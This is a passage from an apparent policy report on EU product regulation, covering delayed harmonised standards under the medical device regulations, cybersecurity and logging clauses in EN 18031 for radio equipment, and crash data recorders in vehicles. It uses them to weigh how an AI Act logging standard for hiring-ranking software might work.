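Standards cited under the old directives did not carry over. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, the Commission's requests for those standards expired with the directives, so the Commission had to request them again. CEN and CENELEC declined its first new request in 2020. The Commission adopted a second on 14 April 2021, and they accepted it on 12 May, according to the European Commission's minutes of a meeting that month, *Meeting of the Medical Devices Coordination Group (MDCG)* (2021). The Medical Devices Regulation took effect two weeks later, on 26 May.

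Parliament and the Council had postponed the law by a year to that date during the pandemic. Without the postponement, the law would have applied almost a year before anyone had agreed to write its standards.

The European Commission cited the first standards on 16 July 2021, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182*. It listed five standards for devices, four of them on sterilisation. A decision on diagnostics, which EUR-Lex dates to 19 July, listed four standards. The table compares these first lists with a June 2026 count by Casus Consulting, a regulatory consultancy.

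| | Medical devices | Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 26 May 2021 | 26 May 2022 |
| First citations | 16 July 2021 | 19 July 2021 |
| Standards in the first decision | 5 | 4 |
| Standards cited by 18 June 2026 | 65 | 23 |
| Standards requested | 277 | 49 |
| Share cited | 23.5% | 47% |

The Commission cited the 65 device standards at an average of about 13 a year. At that rate, the other 212 would take another 16 years, but the pace has picked up. The Commission added three standards in April 2026 and 14 in June (European Commission, 2026). The July draft *Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182 as regards harmonised standards* (European Commission, 2026) would add seven more.

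The June batch, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026), included EN 60601-1, the basic safety standard for electrical medical equipment, which dates from 2006. For five years, a company making patient monitors could design and test to this standard but gained no presumption of conformity by doing so. Much of the gap consisted of standards like this one, which existed but did not yet give that presumption.

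The Commission also now gives manufacturers far more notice when it replaces a cited standard than it gave machine builders in 2009. When it cited updated standards in June 2026, it generally left the old versions valid for 18 months. For the standard on label symbols it allowed five years, until June 2031, because manufacturers had shown how long it takes to change labels.

### Guidance from the regulators

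Guidance was the quickest substitute for harmonised standards. The European Commission's online list of current documents, *Guidance*, contains about 115 numbered papers from the Medical Device Coordination Group, dated 2018 to 2025. More than half first appeared after the Medical Devices Regulation began to apply. A device's class determines whether its manufacturer needs a notified body, but the guidance on classification came out in October 2021, five months after the Regulation began to apply.

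The regulators also kept changing the documents. By early 2025 they had revised their answers on notified bodies five times and their guidance on classifying diagnostics four times. A large share of the documents on the list cover forms, databases, product codes and the designation of notified bodies. A manufacturer can learn from these documents what to put in its technical file, but they rarely replace a test method.

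The authorities lacked the staff to write guidance. According to the European Commission's minutes, *Meeting of the Medical Devices Coordination Group (MDCG)* (2021), members of the group said in October 2021 that the availability of national experts was an obstacle to developing it.

The guidance is not legally binding, but the Medical Devices Regulation requires notified bodies to consider it even when a manufacturer does not claim to follow it. A manufacturer who ignores a guidance document can therefore expect the notified body to ask about it before the device is sold. Guidance has less influence where manufacturers assess their own products, because no one asks about it until an inspection.

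### Common specifications, mostly late

The Commission could also write the technical rules itself, as common specifications. Casus Consulting lists three sets of these under the two regulations. Like the blood-test specifications of 2002, they are nearly compulsory.

The 2020 set of common specifications for reprocessing single-use devices was ready on time. It applies in countries that let hospitals clean and reuse these devices without meeting all of a manufacturer's duties.

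The second set covers class D diagnostics, the highest-risk group. It mainly continues the earlier specifications for blood tests, but adds tests for infections such as syphilis and COVID-19. In October 2021 the Commission expected to adopt it early in 2022, but adopted it only in July, about six weeks after the diagnostics law took effect, and gave manufacturers two years to adapt. Officials moved faster on COVID-19 tests. According to the Commission, once they had finished the technical content for professional tests, they prepared it both as guidance and as a common specification. The guidance appeared in 2021, and the binding version followed a year later.

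The third set caused the most trouble. It covers the products listed in Annex XVI of the Medical Devices Regulation, which resemble medical devices but have no medical purpose: coloured contact lenses, dermal fillers, liposuction equipment, hair-removal lasers and some brain stimulators. In the consolidated text from the European Union (2026), the Regulation applies to these products only once their common specifications apply, so any delay to the specifications also delayed the Regulation for these products.

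The Commission had to adopt these specifications by 26 May 2021 but missed the deadline. According to the May minutes, the delay arose because compliance with a common specification gives a presumption of conformity. The drafters therefore had to name the exact legal requirements the specification covered and ensure that following the text was enough to meet them. They could not do this for clinical evaluation, the assessment of evidence from patients, so the Commission proposed to go ahead with risk management alone and add the rest later.

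Regulators agreed on a draft in September 2021. The Commission still had to consult the public, notify the World Trade Organization and obtain a vote from the member states. It adopted the specifications in December 2022, and they applied from June 2023, two years after the law should have covered these products.

Two of these three sets of common specifications were late, even though such specifications are often described as the fallback when standards bodies are slow. The Commission had the same difficulty as the standards committees, because a text with legal effect has to match the law requirement by requirement. It would have to do the same work if it drafted the AI logging rules itself.

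### Risk management without a citation

Most manufacturers relied on standards that the Commission had not cited and argued that these reflected the state of the art. For example, the current edition of ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, dates from 2019, but the Commission did not cite the European version until May 2022. Manufacturers therefore spent the first year of the Medical Devices Regulation without a cited standard for risk management, one of its central requirements.

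Suppose a firm applied in the summer of 2021 for a certificate for an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Under ISO 14971, the firm has to list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and compare the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk, because the standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable. It then has to reduce the risks that are too high, weigh the remaining risk against the pump's benefits, and keep collecting data after the pump goes on sale.

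One hazard is that a nurse types 100 millilitres an hour instead of 10. If the firm estimates one serious overdose in every 100,000 infusions and its own criteria allow one in 50,000, the pump meets those criteria.

The firm had to justify its choice of standard before it could use this analysis in 2021. This was fairly easy because regulators treated the newest edition as evidence of the state of the art. The state of the art, as ISO 14971 defines it, need not be the most advanced solution.

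Next, the firm had to match the standard's clauses to the law's requirements, as the annex to a cited standard does, and provide its own evidence for any requirements the standard did not cover. A 2021 amendment added the annex for the new regulations to the European edition of ISO 14971. Until then, each manufacturer had to write its own version.

The notified body could not insist that the firm use ISO 14971. The EU courts confirmed in *Orona* in 2023 that manufacturers may choose equivalent alternatives even to cited standards. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, the courts reasoned that accepting only identical safety measures would hinder innovation. But Casus Consulting reports that in practice notified bodies generally expect manufacturers to apply the relevant harmonised standards or provide strong evidence that an alternative is equally safe.

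The notified body could still dispute whether the pump met the law, however. The Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk, which is stricter than meeting a risk limit the firm chose for itself. A reviewer might ask why the pump had no software limit to block implausible rates. If a software limit caught nine in ten typing errors, it would cut the estimated risk to one in a million, and the firm would need a good reason for leaving it out. The firm might reply that doctors sometimes need an unusually high rate in an emergency. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether to accept that answer.

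The citation in May 2022 settled the argument about the method but not the one about the software limit, because a standard that describes a process leaves the decision to the people who follow it. If an AI logging standard only described how to choose relevant events, the provider of the ranking software would likewise have to decide which events to log, and two providers could follow the standard faithfully but keep quite different logs.

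Makers of the simplest devices, such as spectacle frames, use internal control. The Commission first cited a standard for frames under the new law in June 2026, so for five years their makers had neither a cited standard nor an outside check. Frames are therefore a closer parallel to AI systems under internal control than the infusion pump. Neither the regulators' minutes from 2021 nor the Council's later account of the reform mentions problems with frames. The familiar standard may have worked well enough without a citation, or authorities may have had little reason to look for problems.

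### Certificates and three extensions

Everyone else needed a certificate, and there were too few notified bodies to issue them. The new regulations required each body to apply for designation again, under stricter rules. When the Medical Devices Regulation took effect, 50 applications were in progress, but only 20 bodies had been designated for devices and four for diagnostics. Some of the reports that national authorities had to send the Commission had been outstanding since early 2018. By October 2021, 23 bodies had been designated for devices and six for diagnostics.

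In May 2021, 48 notified bodies replied to a European Commission survey of their progress. Most certificates issued under the old directives were going to expire at the very end of the transition period, and the Commission warned of unmanageable peaks of work if manufacturers waited. For diagnostics, notified bodies had issued only 11 certificates in all.

By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the Medical Devices Regulation and issued 1,990 certificates, about one for every four applications. More than 17,000 certificates issued under the previous rules were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. In a 2022 industry survey, the average time to obtain a new certificate was 13 to 18 months, so many manufacturers that had not yet applied could no longer expect one before their old one expired.

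Parliament and the Council responded by extending the deadlines three times. The later dates apply to products with lower risk.

| Amendment | Products already sold under the old rules | New deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2022/112 | Diagnostics | May 2025 to May 2027 |
| Regulation 2023/607 | Medical devices | December 2027 or December 2028 |
| Regulation 2024/1860 | Diagnostics, again | December 2027 to December 2029 |

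The 2023 extension passed quickly and without opposition. Citeline's *EU Gives Final Thumbs Up To Altering Transition Deadlines* attributes this to the urgency of the crisis. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024, sign an agreement with one by September 2024, and leave the device's design and purpose essentially unchanged.

These extensions protected patients' access to existing products and reduced the effect of the missing standards. The maker of an older device could keep selling it under its old certificate without yet proving that it met the new requirements, but the maker of a new device had to prove this before selling it.

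### How much of the delay came from missing standards?

The lack of harmonised standards probably played a minor part in manufacturers' difficulties with the new medical device law. The best evidence is what manufacturers complained about. In October 2021 the Commission told regulators that companies, mainly in one region of Germany, had repeatedly warned that the law would drive vital niche devices off the market. Missing standards were not among the main reasons they gave, which were higher costs, longer certification, stricter demands for clinical evidence, and ethics committees that refused to approve new trials of long-established products. When the regulators discussed access to notified bodies at the same meeting, they pointed to limited capacity, language barriers and high fees.

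The Commission has cited twice as large a share of the requested standards for diagnostics as for devices, and it cited the first diagnostics standards ten months before the diagnostics regulation applied. Yet diagnostics needed two extensions and got a later final deadline than devices. A more likely explanation than missing standards is that the new regulation required outside review for many more diagnostics. By the Commission's estimate, about 8% needed a notified body under the old directive, against about 80% under the new regulation.

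Separately, pandemic travel restrictions kept notified bodies from carrying out on-site audits, and in January 2021 the Commission allowed temporary alternatives such as remote audits. By May, regulators had not reported any use of this permission through the official channel, although some knew of remote audits in their countries.

Delays to the database, Eudamed, mostly hindered the monitoring of devices after sale. Eudamed is supposed to hold records of devices, certificates and serious incidents. In 2021 the Commission was still developing the module for incident reports, and regulators published alternative procedures for use until the system worked. In August 2026 notified bodies were still asking for access to it, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*.

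Missing standards did add to the queue, because a reviewer who cannot rely on a cited standard has more to examine in each file. The Medical Device Coordination Group says that cited standards generally make conformity assessment quicker and less burdensome. No survey separates the extra time from the rest of the review, so its size is a matter of judgement. But even if the Commission had cited all 277 device standards in May 2021, 20 notified bodies would still have faced thousands of applications that had to meet new demands for clinical evidence.

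This limits how far the medical precedent applies to AI. Where providers assess their own systems, they do not have to wait for a notified body, so the queues that were the most visible failure of the medical regulations would not recur. Those systems would also not get the outside review that caused the queues.

### Consistency and market surveillance

Notified bodies often face complaints that they treat similar products differently. In *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, Gemmell (2026) blames the backlogs on the shortage of notified bodies and criticises inconsistent interpretation across EU countries. She is head of regulatory affairs at InnoScot Health, which helps develop medical innovations, so she sees the system from the applicant's side.

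Governments evidently accept part of this criticism. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report on the reform, records member states' support for more uniform practices among notified bodies. The Commission had already acted in May 2026 with Implementing Regulation 2026/977, meant to make conformity assessment more predictable and consistent. The industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, welcomed the regulation in *MedTech Monthly* (2026).

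Neither Gemmell nor the Council gives a figure for how often notified bodies disagree. The infusion pump example suggests that reviewers would differ less over the choice of standard than over how much risk to accept. More citations would therefore remove only some of the inconsistency.

The day after the Medical Devices Regulation took effect, the authorities still disagreed about which of its surveillance rules applied to older devices sold under the directives. The Commission's lawyers thought that only rules with an equivalent in the directives applied. Several countries wanted all of them to apply, including the requirement for regular safety reports from manufacturers. The regulators set up a task force and published its answer as guidance in October 2021. The question was a legal one, so no technical standard would have resolved it.

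Joint market surveillance was at an early stage too. In October 2021 the European Commission presented a preliminary outline of a European programme to align how countries carry out checks, and some authorities asked for more central coordination of critical cases. The minutes contain no numbers for inspections, faulty devices or withdrawals, so they cannot show whether devices certified without cited standards were less safe.

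There is better evidence of how authorities treated firms waiting for new certificates. They chose leniency over strict enforcement to avoid shortages in hospitals. Some countries used national exemptions to keep niche devices available. In December 2022 the Medical Device Coordination Group published a common approach to devices whose old certificate expired before a new one arrived, so that authorities would treat them consistently. Authorities could treat the missing certificate as a formal breach and give the manufacturer time to correct it, as long as the device posed no unacceptable risk.

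An authority would have less reason to be as lenient with the ranking software, because an employer can sort applications without it. But the authority might well treat a log that records too little as a formal breach too, and ask for an update before considering a fine.

### The reform proposal

Repeated extensions eventually became an argument for changing the law. In October 2024 Parliament asked the Commission for a systematic revision of both regulations, as Euronews reported. The Commission then evaluated them and found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service. The Council's progress report adds that the extensions had not solved the underlying problems.

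On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to both laws. It expects them to save €3.3 billion a year, €2.4 billion of it in administrative costs, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025). EPR's *European Commission proposes a Regulation to simplify rules* reports that notified bodies would face time limits for their assessments and that the European Medicines Agency would coordinate more of the work. Requirements would be lighter for devices based on well-established technology. The proposal would also tighten oversight of notified bodies and create a procedure for settling their disputes with manufacturers.

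Most of the proposed reform addresses the shortage of notified bodies and the differences between them, which fits the evidence on what caused the delays. But several governments fear that lower fees for small manufacturers would threaten the finances of smaller notified bodies, and some doubt that the proposed dispute procedure would work.

As part of the reform, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend the list of product laws in the AI Act's Annex I to limit how far the Act applies to medical devices. Several member states supported the idea. In separate negotiations on the AI Act in May 2026, however, legislators agreed to keep medical technology under the high-risk requirements. MedTech Europe then said it would argue for separate rules through the medical device reform.

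The proposal is not yet law. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council adopted its position on 8 December 2026 (TÜV-Verband, *Medizinprodukte*). TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that this position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is fair because lighter review would shorten the queue and leave more of the work to market surveillance. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text, and until they do, manufacturers remain bound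 by the 2017 regulations and the extended deadlines.

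## Cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, 2021 to 2026

The Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 (2014/53/EU) covers products that communicate by radio, such as baby monitors. Under its cybersecurity requirements, a manufacturer can use internal control only if it follows a cited standard, whereas an infusion pump needs a notified body with or without one. Because radio equipment manufacturers needed cited standards to use internal control, the Commission postponed the requirements by a year to let the standards bodies finish, and then cited the standards with restrictions. Two of the three standards have clauses on logging, so they are examples of what a cited logging requirement can look like.

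### Three general requirements

Several of the directive's requirements apply only once the Commission activates them for particular kinds of equipment. In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council examined internet-connected toys and found signs of weak protection of children's privacy and safety. In February 2018 the Commission called a special meeting to consider activating such requirements, as Bentje, Frei and colleagues recount in *5 vor 12 in der Cybersicherheit* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers. Activation was quick because it did not need a new law.

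In October 2021 the Commission activated three requirements through *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2022). The table shows which equipment each requirement covers and which part of the later standard, EN 18031, supports it.

| Requirement | Equipment covered | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Do not harm the network or misuse its resources | Anything that can communicate over the internet, directly or through another device | EN 18031-1 |
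| Protect personal data and privacy | Internet-connected equipment, childcare equipment, toys and wearables, if they can process personal, traffic or location data | EN 18031-2 |
| Support features that protect against fraud | Internet-connected equipment that lets the user transfer money or virtual currency | EN 18031-3 |

Toys, childcare equipment and wearables fall under the privacy requirement even if they never go online, because someone could intercept their radio signals. Medical devices are exempt from all three requirements. Equipment covered by the EU's aviation, vehicle and road-toll laws is exempt from the privacy and fraud requirements, because those laws already deal with related risks.

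The requirements are very general. A baby monitor has to incorporate "safeguards" for privacy, but the requirement does not mention passwords, encryption or updates. Its maker could not tell from the text whether a four-digit PIN was enough, or whether the monitor had to record failed login attempts.

### What a standards gap would have cost

A manufacturer that fully applies a cited standard may assess its own product against these requirements. If it applies the standard only in part, or if no cited standard exists, it must use one of two procedures that involve a notified body. In one, the notified body examines and certifies the design, and the manufacturer ensures that production matches it. In the other, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system.

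The directive thus preserves the outside check that ministers wanted in 1985 for any product made without a standard. This check can delay products when standards are missing. In April 2023 only four notified bodies, concentrated in two countries, could assess the new requirements, according to Euro Security's *Euralarm calls for postponement of the applicability date of the RED DA* (2023). Euralarm, an association of the fire safety and security industry, expected demand to overwhelm them. Manufacturers would have had to stop putting products on the EU market while they waited for an assessment.

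Euralarm's members would have had to pay for these assessments, so they had an interest in a delay. But four notified bodies probably could not have assessed every new model of phone, watch and doorbell in time.

The AI Act lets the provider of the ranking software use internal control with or without a cited standard, so the provider would not face such a queue.

### Why the Commission moved the date

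The requirements were originally due to apply from 1 August 2024. The Commission ordered the standards in August 2022 and wanted them by 30 September 2023, which left ten months for the Commission to assess and cite them and for manufacturers to apply them. CEN and CENELEC then asked for at least nine more months, which would have moved delivery to the end of June 2024 at the earliest, one month before the requirements were due to apply.

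In July 2023 the Commission moved the date to 1 August 2025. It did not need a new law from Parliament and the Council because the date was set in its own delegated regulation. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) explains that no one had written harmonised standards on these subjects before. It also concedes that compliance without standards would be "very cumbersome", although their use is voluntary.

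The Commission had consulted the public for four weeks and received 45 replies, 36 of them from industry and two from consumer associations. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.7.2023 amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2023) summarises the main objections and answers them:

- Some respondents considered wireless devices so insecure that manufacturers had to act urgently. The Commission replied that standards would let manufacturers assess their own products and give notified bodies a benchmark.
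- Some wanted a longer delay. The Commission saw no reason to go beyond what CEN and CENELEC had requested.
- Certain laboratories reported that they were already prepared. The Commission pointed out that manufacturers could still comply early if they wished.

The reply on urgency is the weakest because it explains why standards are useful but does not weigh their benefit against another year of insecure toys and baby monitors. The Commission gave no estimate of that harm, or of the cost to manufacturers of keeping the original date. Firms that could comply early had little commercial reason to do so while competitors waited. Even so, experts from the member states unanimously endorsed the postponement.

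The postponement proved largely justified. CEN approved the standards on 1 August 2024, the day the requirements were originally due to apply. The Commission cited them on 28 January 2025, so without the postponement the requirements would have applied for about six months without cited standards. Instead, manufacturers had about six months to apply the cited standards before the requirements took effect.

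The work took about two and a half years from order to citation, less than half the six-year average for standards. The extra time also let the number of notified bodies grow. Twenty-four could carry out cybersecurity assessments when the European Commission published its *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*, shortly before the requirements took effect.

### How a manufacturer applies EN 18031

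Under EN 18031, the manufacturer first identifies the product's assets, meaning the things in it that need protection. In a baby monitor, these include the video of the child, the password and the software that encrypts the connection. For each asset or protective mechanism, the manufacturer follows a decision tree that ends in "pass", "fail" or "not applicable", and justifies its path through the tree in writing. An assessor reads the justification and then tests the product.

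This makes the standard more flexible than the blood-test specifications, which set numbers for every manufacturer. It also leaves more to judgement, and the Commission objected to some of the options the standards bodies had left open.

### Four restrictions

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) cited all three parts of EN 18031 but attached restrictions to each. Where a restriction applies, a manufacturer can follow every clause of the standard and still lack the presumption of conformity for the requirement it covers.

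One restriction concerns passwords and applies to all three parts of the standard. The standard let manufacturers give users the option of not setting a password, and the Commission thought this left the risk of unauthorised access unresolved. If the maker of a smart lamp lets owners skip the password, it gains no presumption of conformity and has to hire a notified body, even if it documents this choice exactly as the standard requires. If it makes the password compulsory, it can use internal control.

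Part 2 has an additional restriction for toys and childcare equipment. The presumption holds for these products only if a parent or guardian can control access. The restriction was added because Part 2 allows several ways to control who may use a function or see a child's data, and some of them might not work with parental control. The maker of a talking doll can meet this condition through the doll's design, just as the lamp maker can meet the password condition.

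Part 3 offered makers of payment devices four ways to show that software updates are secure: digital signatures, secure communication, access control or some other method. The Commission decided that none was sufficient alone to protect money, and it withheld the presumption of conformity for this part of the assessment. According to its guidance, a manufacturer to which the update clause applies needs a notified body regardless of the product's design.

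This restriction goes further than the Commission's reasoning requires. A smartwatch that combines digital signatures with secure communication and access control does not rely on a single method, but its maker still cannot use internal control for the fraud requirement. The Commission could have made the presumption conditional on a combination of methods, as it made the presumption for toys conditional on parental control. It may have been unwilling to write its own technical specification into a citation decision. The restriction covers only fraud, so the watch can still gain the presumption for network protection and privacy.

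The remaining restriction matters most for logging. Each requirement in EN 18031 comes with sections headed "rationale" and "guidance", which explain the aim and give examples. The Commission found that these sections set no specifications and excluded them from the presumption of conformity in all three parts. A manufacturer does not need a notified body because of this, but it cannot claim that its product conforms simply because it matches the examples.

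Citation with restrictions gave the Commission an alternative to the outright refusals that had delayed construction standards. If it had sent EN 18031 back over passwords and updates, the revision could easily have taken longer than the six months that remained. Citing it with restrictions let most manufacturers use internal control and confined the gap mainly to payment devices. However, a firm that reads the standard without the citation decision may wrongly believe it has a presumption of conformity.

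The Commission could treat an AI logging standard the same way. If the standard let providers choose whether to log overruled rankings, the Commission could cite it but withhold the presumption of conformity from providers that chose not to log them. Those providers would have to prove by other means that their logs were sufficient, but they would not need a notified body.

### What the logging clauses require

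Only the parts on privacy and fraud require logging. In Part 1, on network protection, CEN/CENELEC included mechanisms for monitoring and controlling network traffic instead. The logging clauses in Part 2, CEN/CENELEC's *Common security requirements for radio equipment* (2024), contain four requirements:

| Subject | Requirement | How the assessor tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Log internal activities relevant to privacy assets and their protection, unless a law prohibits it | Trigger each event the manufacturer has listed and look for it in the log |
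| Storage | Keep the log in memory that survives a loss of power, unless the log is stored outside the product | Trigger events and check that they are in that memory |
| Quantity | Always keep the latest event and a minimum number of the most recent ones | Trigger as many events as the manufacturer has promised to keep, and count them |
| Time | Add a timestamp, or other time information if the product has no real-time clock | Check the entries with and without real time available |

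Part 3, CEN/CENELEC's *EN 18031-3:2024* (2024), follows the same structure for financial assets.

Like the AI Act, the clause on events depends on the word "relevant". The guidance gives typical examples, such as adding, editing or deleting personal data, permitted and refused access attempts, changes to privacy settings, and switching security sensors on or off. For payment devices, it adds events that trigger a financial transaction. But these examples appear only in the sections that the Commission excluded from the presumption. Under the guidance, the manufacturer decides what the logs are for, who will read them and what data to collect.

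Suppose the maker of a baby monitor lists three relevant events: opening the video stream, entering a wrong password and changing the password. The assessor enters a wrong password, disconnects the power, restarts the monitor and looks for the log entry. If the entry is there with the correct time information, the monitor passes this part of the test.

Now suppose the manufacturer forgot to list the pairing of a new phone, an event that would let a stranger watch the child. The list is then incomplete, because the standard requires a description of every relevant activity. But the prescribed tests cover only the events on the list, and none checks whether the list is complete. The clause on deleting personal data is stricter, because the assessor has to search the product for data that the manufacturer failed to mention. The standards bodies could have required a similar search for missing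 events.

The requirement on quantity is equally open-ended. It is meant to preserve enough records for an investigation, but it sets no number. A manufacturer that promises to keep the last 20 events passes the counting test if the product keeps 20. An intruder who made 20 more wrong password guesses would push the earlier entries out of the log.

The rule on time information allows for cheap products that have no clock. The guidance accepts a record of the number of seconds since the product was switched on, or just the order of events. An investigator could then establish that a wrong password was entered before the settings were changed, but perhaps not the day on which this happened.

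These clauses specify how a log must work but leave open most of what it must contain. An inspector can use them to check within hours whether a product records what its maker promised. They help much less in a dispute over whether the maker promised enough, which is also the harder question for the ranking software. The draft AI standard from CEN at least has its own clause on identifying the events to log.

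Some of this openness is justified because the same text has to work for a doll, a doorbell and a fitness tracker. Logs also create a privacy risk. The guidance recommends recording only the personal data that investigators of a security breach absolutely need, and a long compulsory list of events could conflict with that aim.

### Enforcement since August 2025

Authorities announced different approaches. The Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure, RDI, promised in a press release to monitor compliance actively from 1 August 2025 (PONT Data&Privacy, *Stricter security requirements for wireless devices starting Aug. 1, 2025*, 2025).

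The British government chose more lenient enforcement at first in Northern Ireland, where the EU rules also apply. Under its factsheet, *Regulation (EU) 2022/30*, authorities initially focus on advice and support, and use their discretion while businesses adapt. When the factsheet was updated on 16 December 2025, more than four months after the requirements began to apply, the government still intended to put the necessary enforcement measures in place "later this year".

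Shortly before the deadline, an official from the Bundesnetzagentur, which supervises radio equipment in Germany, explained in the webinar by Bentje and colleagues how the authority would treat existing stock. For imports, it goes by the date of customs clearance. A shop can therefore still sell a baby monitor that cleared customs in July 2025, even if it fails the new requirements. For equipment made in the European Economic Area, the authority asks whether it was already in the sales warehouse, and treats the production date as a clue. So an inspector who finds an insecure product has to establish its history before deciding whether there is a breach.

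The same official presented a planned form for grading risks. For each scenario, the inspector describes the hazard, the users affected and the severity of the harm, then estimates the probability of each of up to five steps leading to that harm. For a baby monitor, the steps might be that a stranger finds it online, guesses the password and watches the child. The worst scenario determines the overall risk. The form should help inspectors treat similar cases the same way, although two inspectors could still give the same step different probabilities.

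Published results contain little about cybersecurity so far. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) reported deficiencies affecting 7.7 million items of electronic equipment in 2025, including missing CE markings and details of the responsible company. According to the agency's breakdown, these came from 9,791 non-compliant products, 7,290 of them through cooperation with customs. The same presentation lists checks of new requirements for certain classes of radio equipment as future plans, with the common USB-C charging port as the example. Cybersecurity checks were therefore probably not yet routine by the end of 2025.

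The European Commission (2026) reported in June that a joint European campaign also tested radio-controlled toys, but for signal interference. An official can spot a missing CE marking on the box, but checking the logging clauses requires the technical file, a working product and someone who can read the product's memory.

The Commission had cited standards for manufacturers to use six months before the requirements applied, so missing standards can explain little of this slow start, except for payment devices. Authorities also need equipment, trained staff and, in Northern Ireland, enforcement measures. Even if the Commission cites an AI logging standard before December 2027, the first year of enforcement may consist largely of advice.

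### Replacement in December 2027

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals the three cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment from 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. The Act covers hardware and software with or without a radio, and includes every element of those requirements. It will rely on its own harmonised standards, which are to build partly on EN 18031.

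The public consultation on the repeal drew 19 replies. Most supported the repeal because they saw no purpose in two overlapping sets of rules. Some respondents asked what would happen to the existing standards. In the memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 16.2.2026 repealing Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2026), the European Commission answered that it plans to delete the references to EN 18031 from its list of harmonised standards after the repeal. By the time of the repeal, the requirements will have applied for about 28 months, slightly less than the time between the order for the standards and their citation.

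Authorities can still act against products that entered the market during those 28 months. An inspector who examines a 2026 baby monitor in 2029 will have to judge it by the old requirements, even though new models will have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act.

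## Recording duties in vehicles and machinery, 2014 to 2027

The logging clauses for radio equipment let manufacturers, such as makers of baby monitors, decide which events to record, while vehicle law lists the data that carmakers must record. The new Machinery Regulation uses general wording, as the radio equipment clauses do, but adds a duty to record the safety decisions of certain machines. This makes it the most similar of the three to the AI Act's logging duty.

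### Event data recorders: a list in the law

An event data recorder stores a car's speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash. Parliament and the Council made it compulsory in Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 but left the technical rules for later. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022) supplied them, mostly by referring to *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) from UNECE, the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules.

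The EU published the UN text in July 2021, almost a year before the duty began to apply to new types of car and van on 6 July 2022. Since July 2024 it has applied to every new car and van. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2220* (2024) sets separate rules for heavy vehicles.

The recorder keeps overwriting a temporary memory, and saves the data permanently when one of these things happens:

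- The car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h, lengthwise or sideways, within 150 milliseconds.
- An airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset deploys.
- A system that protects people outside the car, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates.

The UN regulation then gives the period, sampling rate and accuracy for each item of data. The table shows a selection.

| Data | Period | Readings per second | Accuracy |
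|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 seconds before the crash | 2 | ±1 km/h |
| Accelerator position | 5 seconds before | 2 | ±5% |
| Brake pedal on or off | 5 seconds before | 2 | None set |
| Steering angle | 5 seconds before | 2 | ±5% |
| Status of automatic emergency braking | 5 seconds before | 2 | None set |
| Driver's seat belt | 1 second before | Single reading | None set |
| Change in forward speed | Up to 250 milliseconds after the crash begins | 100 | ±10% |
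| Time until the driver's front airbag fires | During the crash | Single reading | ±2 milliseconds |

A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres between consecutive readings of its speed. An investigator can see from these readings whether the driver braked before hitting a wall, but can locate the start of braking only to within several metres.

The memory must hold at least three events. If an airbag fires, the recorder locks the data so that a later event cannot overwrite them. The recorder must be impossible to switch off.

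Legislators also decided that the recorder must leave out the driver's identity, the car's location and identification number, and the date and time. Investigators instead get two counts of how often the car had been switched on, one from the time of the crash and one from the time of the download. If the counts are 4,210 and 4,211, the crash probably happened on the last drive. The ranking software's log could not be this anonymous, because an investigator has to find a particular applicant's ranking.

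### Testing the recorder before sale

Cars need type approval, which means that a national authority must approve a representative vehicle before the manufacturer can sell that type. For the recorder, the manufacturer submits a description of the triggers, the storage capacity and the data, with instructions for reading the data. UNECE also requires the recorder to work in the frontal and side crash tests that the car must already undergo. After the tests, the required data must be in the memory in the right format, and the field that shows whether the file is complete must read "yes".

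This test is stricter than the one for radio equipment, where the assessor triggers only the events that the manufacturer chose to list. A carmaker that left out the rear seat belts would have a visible gap in the file. It can omit an item only if the car has no suitable sensor for it, and if a sensor has failed, the recorder must log the failure.

Engine and brake data need not meet the accuracy requirements in the crash test, because those systems may not operate normally during it. The authority therefore learns more about how well the recorder measures the crash than about how well it captures what a driver did in the seconds before impact.

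After approval, the authority may inspect production at any time, normally does so every two years, and can withdraw the approval. The European Commission also requires manufacturers to enable garages to check the recorder's warning light at periodic inspections and, where the car's technology allows, the integrity of its software. Manufacturers must protect the data against manipulation and may not offer wireless access to it.

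### Tachographs: a record with a limit to compare it with

Lorries and coaches carry an older kind of recorder, the tachograph, which authorities use to enforce limits on driving time. Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 lists what a digital tachograph records: speed and distance, the time, the driver's identity and activity, certain vehicle positions, faults, and details of calibration and repairs. The Commission sets the technical specifications itself, in binding legislation.

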